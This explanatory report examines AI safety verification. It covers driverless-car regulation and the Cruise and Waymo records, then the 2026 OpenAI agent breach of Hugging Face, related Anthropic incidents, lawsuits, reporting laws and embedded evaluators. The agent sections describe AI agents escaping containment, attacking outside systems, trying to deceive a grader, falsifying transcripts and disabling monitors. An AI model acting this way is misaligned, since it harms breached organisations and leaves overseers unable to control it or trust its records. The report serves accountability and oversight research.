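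Companies described their testing and certified that their vehicles met the requirements. State officials judged the application along with the company's record so far, but did not give the cars a driving test. Each stage of the process therefore depended on honest reporting.

In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

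On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and adding to her injuries.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day with a video that included the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had not seen that part of the video, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that poor internet connections had disrupted the video in some meetings, and that staff had relied on the video instead of describing what had happened.

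Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to fix the software that controlled how they responded after a collision, but its relations with regulators were harder to repair. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal regulators, omitting the dragging, and a month later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public.

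Waymo kept its permits throughout. California licensed each company separately, so it could stop one operator without taking every driverless car off the road. Waymo's service kept growing, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The latest covers driving up to June 2026. *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data to Human*, a paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, gives the equivalent figures up to October 2023, the month of the Cruise crash.

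| | To October 2023 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 7.14 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 2.80 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −85% | −82% |
| Waymo injury crashes (calculated) | About 3 | About 182 |

Waymo's advantage relative to the human benchmark hardly changed while its mileage grew 38-fold. Its own crash rate appears to have risen by more than half, but the earlier rate is based on about three crashes, so chance could explain the rise. Waymo had also moved into new areas, and it now adjusts the human benchmark to reflect the streets its cars use most.

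Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected from the human benchmark. Expected deaths are too few to compare Waymo with human drivers on deaths alone. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the same distance.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but they are more credible than an ordinary company claim. The crashes come from reports that federal regulators require, and Waymo releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Reviewers can check the method, but not necessarily whether every crash report is complete.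 Cruise had published a favourable comparison of its own earlier in 2023, and the false report it later admitted to was the kind such comparisons rely on.

The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car is probably smaller. It excludes motorways, and none of the five areas has much snow. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would remove the whole difference.

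It is harder to credit California's permits with making Waymo's cars safer. Waymo also operates in Arizona, Texas and Georgia, none of which had a comparable sequence of permits when it started there. Its injury-crash rate per million miles is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix, 0.52 in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, so its cars don't have fewer injury crashes per mile where the permits are stricter. This doesn't show that the permits were useless, because traffic differs between the cities and software that Waymo improved to satisfy California drives its cars everywhere.

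If the figures are roughly right, Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. A rule that kept them from driving 10 million miles would therefore lead to about 31 more injury crashes, assuming that people drove those miles instead. Regulators already had some evidence of this advantage in October 2023, since Waymo's cars had three injury crashes over 7 million miles and human drivers would have had about 20. But that distance provides almost no evidence about rare events, such as a person being trapped under a car, the situation in which Cruise's software failed. Staged release makes most sense for such dangers if each stage is large enough to provide new evidence and small enough to limit the damage.

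### What people say they would use

Surveys are a more direct way to ask whether checks would encourage people to use AI. In a 2025 global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, most respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances such as human oversight, monitoring and independent checks. Taken at face value, this would mean that verification widens the range of safe deployment.

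But the same study found that more people regularly used AI than said they were willing to trust it, and that many employees relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Many people evidently use systems they say they distrust, perhaps because an employer requires it or because the tool saves enough time to be worth the risk. Survey respondents can also ask for independent checks without having to read an audit or go without the system while they wait for one.

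Driverless cars show a similar gap between attitudes and use. The motoring association AAA found in early 2025 that most American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, while Waymo's ridership was growing quickly. AAA surveyed the whole country, but Waymo served only a few cities, and its riders may have been the least fearful people there. Still, a demand forecast based on the survey alone would have missed the growth among people who could order a ride.

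Companies' answers need similar caution. The 23 employers who told Wright and colleagues that New York's law didn't apply to them had a legal interest in saying so, and nobody checked their hiring systems. A hospital manager may sincerely say that an audit would lead the hospital to buy an AI system, but the decision could still depend on price, staff resistance or whether the system works with existing records.

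Survey questions also tend to be about trust in AI as a whole, so the answers don't distinguish greater use of safe systems from greater use of all systems. A better test would offer hospitals or employers the same set of AI systems and give the audit results to only some of these buyers, chosen at random. Researchers could then check whether buyers who saw the results bought more of the systems that had passed, and fewer of those that had failed, than buyers who didn't see them.

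## Reviews of the 2026 AI agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

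The harm came before any release decision, so a check just before release would have come too late. Several groups have since investigated the breach, which makes it possible to compare what each learned from it.

### From the first signs to disclosure

The fullest chronology is in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
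| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through a shared server that supplies them with software. An internal team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The server has failed. Responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
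| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two attacks, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
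| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's staff saw agents getting onto the internet 46 days before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Learning from a failure takes several steps, and OpenAI went wrong at more than one. People noticed the agents' behaviour, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were leaving one another messages on the server, or why it mattered. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the flaw that the agents had used, removed a shared password and told the server's developer, JFrog. These were sensible responses to a software fault, but they did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for faults, and the agents found another way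 out almost as soon as the tests resumed. Airlines similarly failed to learn from near misses that did not resemble a known kind of accident.

The alert that started OpenAI's response came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company could have established the whole sequence of events from its own records.

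### What each inquiry could see

| Inquiry | Evidence | Main limits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems, including more than 17,000 recorded events | No access to the agents' reasoning or instructions | An autonomous agent carried out the attack |
| OpenAI | Its own logs, staff, training records and models | It was reviewing itself | Persistent models with impossible tasks cheated, and existing controls were too weak |
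| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI set the scope and could redact | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack |
| California's attorney general | Subpoenas, public material and what OpenAI supplied | The state says OpenAI withheld most of what it needed | The attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI had misled the public |

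Hugging Face was the first to disclose, although it had the least information about the cause. It did not know which model had powered the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion, and that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he did not believe there had been any malicious intent.

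METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, provided the independent review. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. From a sample of 100 messages, they estimate that their final set of transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message-board activity.

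OpenAI limited the independent review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The review also didn't cover how OpenAI investigated or what it planned to change. So the review can support claims about what the agents did, but not about whether OpenAI's managers responded well. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can issue subpoenas and decide for itself what an investigation of an air crash should cover.

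Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They also say they knew a harsh review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings. The disclosure is to their credit, and it shows that even an unpaid reviewer can have a reason to go easy on a company.

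The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and tended to describe other agents' conduct too charitably. Wijk and colleagues found no case of lying but could not rule it out. An auditor who relies on the audited company's AI model to read the evidence must still trust much of what that model reports.

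### Three differences between the reviews

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to look for solutions to the test online, but the outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the grader to reject answers obtained by the wrong method, a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

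The difference matters for prevention because a developer can keep answers out of reach if agents are after those, but agents looking for ways to deceive a grader may cause trouble in any test that includes tasks they can't complete honestly. The evidence on impossible tasks fits the deception account well. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, might therefore do more to prevent such incidents than hiding the answers.

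The reviews also give different impressions of how unusual the behaviour was. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. The full combination may have been rare, but the main behaviours involved were not. OpenAI's own review of training records found that agents' out-of-bounds probing of their surroundings had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI's researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

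A third difference concerns whether agents altered the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that a command they appeared to run was not the one they ran. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use different records from the ones the reviewers received, but the two reports don't make clear whether they do. All the falsification the reviewers found was experimental and easy to spot. Still, most of OpenAI's remedies depend on monitoring, so an outsider should determine whether agents can alter the records the monitors use.

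### Announced changes and confirmed ones

OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and OpenAI's internal safety group and a board committee reviewed the remedies. The table separates what OpenAI said it had done from what outsiders have checked.

| Change | Status according to OpenAI | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Block ExploitGym and lock away the research model | Done in July | Outside METR and Redwood's scope |
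| Repair flaws in the software server | Reported to JFrog | JFrog worked on reproducing the flaws and validating the patches, by OpenAI's account |
| Restrict agents' routes to the internet | Under way in August | Outside METR and Redwood's scope |
| Monitor models' written reasoning during training and tests | Expanding, with the aim of covering every model that uses tools | METR agreed in November to assess monitoring |
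| Notify staff within 30 minutes, and pause activity that they can't clear within another 30 | Target and procedure announced | None reported |
| Define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run | In development in August | None reported |

So outsiders had confirmed much of what went wrong but hardly any of the changes OpenAI said it had made. In November, OpenAI agreed to several assessments by outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of these, the METR assessment, could begin to fill this gap.

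OpenAI's strongest claim for the new monitoring is that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the monitor had to find. The claim doesn't show how often the monitor would miss a different kind of misconduct or raise a false alarm. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss them, as pilots did with false terrain warnings. Staff may also let a run continue after a true alarm, as the on-call staff did on 27 June.

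The same caution applies to OpenAI's preliminary finding that, with the instructions and software it uses in products, its models attacked infrastructure less than 1 per cent as often as in a simpler test set-up. This is useful evidence about customers' use of the models, but the breach happened in research, where OpenAI deliberately leaves such protections out.

OpenAI also paused some of its work. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A pause limits exposure while engineers make repairs, but it doesn't show that the repairs work. To show that, a developer could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough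 for a particular use, and let outsiders challenge it. OpenAI's August plan lists controls and their purposes but doesn't commit the company to writing a safety case before it resumes high-risk tests.

### Did the lessons hold?

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

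Containment failed again in September, although OpenAI had made it the first part of its plan. The company responded better than in June, when staff traced an alert to a particular test and left it running. This time it stopped the run and disclosed the incident within about a week. But the September incident appears to have been much less serious, so it doesn't show how well the new procedures would work against hundreds of agents acting together.

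OpenAI's own findings give more reason to doubt the monitoring. In early October, the company reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which cites the state's complaint. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, but they weaken its claim that a monitor tested on the July incident would catch the next one.

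OpenAI has also told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. As with pilots' reports, the count doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone.

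### Anthropic's breaches and the Australian portal

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, so breaches went undisclosed for up to almost four months. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted cyber tests by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

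These are again the company's own accounts of what it changed. OpenAI's agents defeated existing controls, while Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured tests. A checklist before each test might prevent configuration errors, but it would do much less against agents that can find unknown flaws.

The companies also share suppliers. ITPro has reported that Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, was the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside tester can therefore cause harm as well as detect it, and one firm's mistake can affect several developers at once. If the first developer to discover such a mistake tells only its own engineers, the others remain exposed, as TWA's pilots did after United warned only its own.

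The people whose systems an agent enters also need to know quickly. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. The portal held Medicare data, and the Australian government learned of the intrusion only after a delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in September, at least two months later. Hugging Face had detected the breach of its own systems, so it could start replacing credentials before it knew who was responsible. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't do that, and depends on the developer to search its own records and get in touch.

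### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and attributes the failures to a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It also accuses the company of thwarting the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

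No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's own report supports the allegation that it missed or ignored signs of trouble, since it describes the alert of 27 June and the advice to carry on. The state's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of the breach from Hugging Face, but the report describes OpenAI finding evidence on 20 July and informing Hugging Face. The allegations about culture, misleading statements and obstruction rest for now on the state's word. Internal documents would be the best evidence on all three.

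The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

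### Will lawsuits make reviews less candid?

Legal exposure gives a company reasons to disclose less. California's complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including the count of 80 and its October report on disabled monitoring. Other developers will notice that OpenAI would have had less to admit if it had looked less carefully. OpenAI's report also says that lawyers hired outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist them. This is normal after a breach, but American courts may let a company keep such experts' work confidential, so outsiders may never see the most candid analysis.

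A lawsuit can also force the disclosure of information that voluntary reviews omit. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. It could cover what OpenAI excluded from the METR and Redwood review, such as who decided to keep the tests running and why. But much of this would stay private if the parties settled. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the breach, so OpenAI would find it hard to hide the evidence even if California's case ended early.

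OpenAI has kept publishing so far, releasing its October and November findings after California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. This is weak evidence of openness, because nobody outside the company knows what it chose not to publish, and the state's central complaint is that it received too little. Companies could plausibly keep publishing polished reports but become more reluctant to share raw records or to write down frank criticism of their own decisions.

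Aviation law partly solves this problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from use in lawsuits for damages, while allowing the underlying facts as evidence. Legislators could protect the analysis in an AI incident review in the same way and still let prosecutors obtain the logs, emails and test records. An engineer could then write that a decision was a mistake without giving the other side its best evidence, and the company would gain nothing by hiding the facts. This protection should not cover false statements or a failure to warn victims.

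METR has proposed independent investigations with a wider scope, according to The Decoder. Investigators would trace misbehaviour back to the training that reinforced it and judge whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower investigation first to establish the basic facts. The August review was roughly this narrower kind, and nobody has yet published a wider investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

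### Duties to report and shared databases

Several laws now require developers to report serious AI incidents, but their definitions may leave out cases like the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the July agents met those conditions. The state has instead brought its case under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

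New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the same 72-hour deadline as the Illinois law. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it is less clear how it applies to a research model that a company never releases. A better rule would count any unauthorised access to someone else's systems as a reportable incident, even if the model was not on sale and no one was hurt. It would also require the developer to tell the victim, who might not find out from a report to a government agency.

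Shared databases are less developed still. The non-profit AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor both draw largely on news reports. They can help researchers find known cases, but they rarely contain the logs or records of internal decisions needed to explain one, and they miss failures that companies don't disclose. Software security has a more useful system, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It now lists one of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found, so any organisation that runs the same server can look it up and install the fix. There is no comparable entry, with a tested fix, for the agents' use of shared servers as message boards.

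A confidential scheme like NASA's, with similar protection for people who report, could collect such cases from engineers before anyone suffers a breach. The engineers' reports would need details that pilots' reports usually lack, such as the number of runs and which safeguards were on. A developer could then check whether a behaviour it had seen twice was common elsewhere.

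## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach began after the harm and took six days. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, often for months, with access to its internal systems or staff, and might notice problems while a model is still in training. Most earlier outside testing was more limited. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as evaluations of models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims.

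On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

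- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and doesn't make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board directly. The developer can redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only for a limited time before publication.
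- The developer doesn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding if they reach such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Customers' data is an exception.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which now have agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI, so they had an interest in asking for generous terms. They signed in a personal capacity, alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

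### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

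METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish, an arrangement that falls well short of the Forum's conditions.

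SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working under the lowest tier's terms as it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If its review never appears, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic blocked it. A favourable review therefore deserves less weight than the same review from METR would. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

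### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro describes Transluce's task.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a METR assessment of its monitoring.
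- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements.

Apollo's work is verification in the strict sense because it starts from four specific claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR's work at Anthropic is broader. Checking a specific claim requires less access, but an evaluator who checks only agreed claims is less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of. For example, in early June OpenAI's managers would probably not have thought to make a claim about message boards on a software server.

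The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear |
| Systems open to them | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with the exceptions above | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints, records of agents' behaviour and monitoring records from one training run |
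| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear |
| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Two reports, after redaction | Yes, after redaction |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can contest in public | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information |
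| Funding | METR takes no payment but accepts free access and use of models | Unclear | As at Anthropic |

OpenAI can withhold data from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but not merely because the data is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

A further restriction applies to what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. But engineers may choose not to mention such things if they know Apollo will ask OpenAI to confirm them.

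### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

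OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

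These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, since an employee doesn't need approval to talk to each colleague. OpenAI is only partly right about standards. No standard binds the whole industry, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and pointed to AEF-1, a standard that some evaluators had begun to use.

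Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the agreements don't meet the pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a much weaker commitment, and did not mention Altman's promise.

Anthropic comes closer to meeting the Forum's condition on access, while OpenAI has more organisations working on sensitive internal material. Neither company yet has several evaluators with as much access as a senior employee.

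There is little evidence so far of what such access achieves at OpenAI. According to CNA, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot last summer, and OpenAI reported fixing those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR has also investigated how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research, in a project Anthropic began planning earlier in 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes it as separate from the embedded evaluators in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The two projects overlapped by two weeks but had different terms, so the results of the research-acceleration project don't show how the October access agreement works.

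The project examined Anthropic's statement, in its August 2026 risk report, that it didn't believe its models had reached a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will strengthen its safeguards. The threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and Anthropic said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Anthropic planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time the threshold was reached.

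METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier version of this argument in May, finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before being able to automate it fully.

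The new investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. This included:

- test scores for unreleased models;
- records of computing power and of improvements in training efficiency;
- staff numbers and records of who had contributed to progress;
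- code output and spending on AI agents;
- surveys and internal documents about AI's contribution to research;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, within a scope that excluded the most sensitive topics.

Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to The Indian Express, three of these finished training between July and October.

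Overall, METR judges that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement also draws on evidence METR could not publish. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a correct answer, and may not apply to less clearly defined work.

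METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the rate of improvement doubled, this would mean that without AI, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that computing power does not explain the acceleration, because growth in computing power did not speed up. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps people with their work and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

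The staff's estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez describes, interprets the published scores differently. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His estimate is outside METR's confidence interval but inside its wider, judgement-based range. Both estimates can be reasonable, because the confidence interval covers uncertainty about the slope of a fitted line,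 while Ord disputes whether the line is the right description.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR also says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't assess this reply without the hidden evidence.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Either explanation would make Anthropic's rate of progress a poor guide to the industry's.

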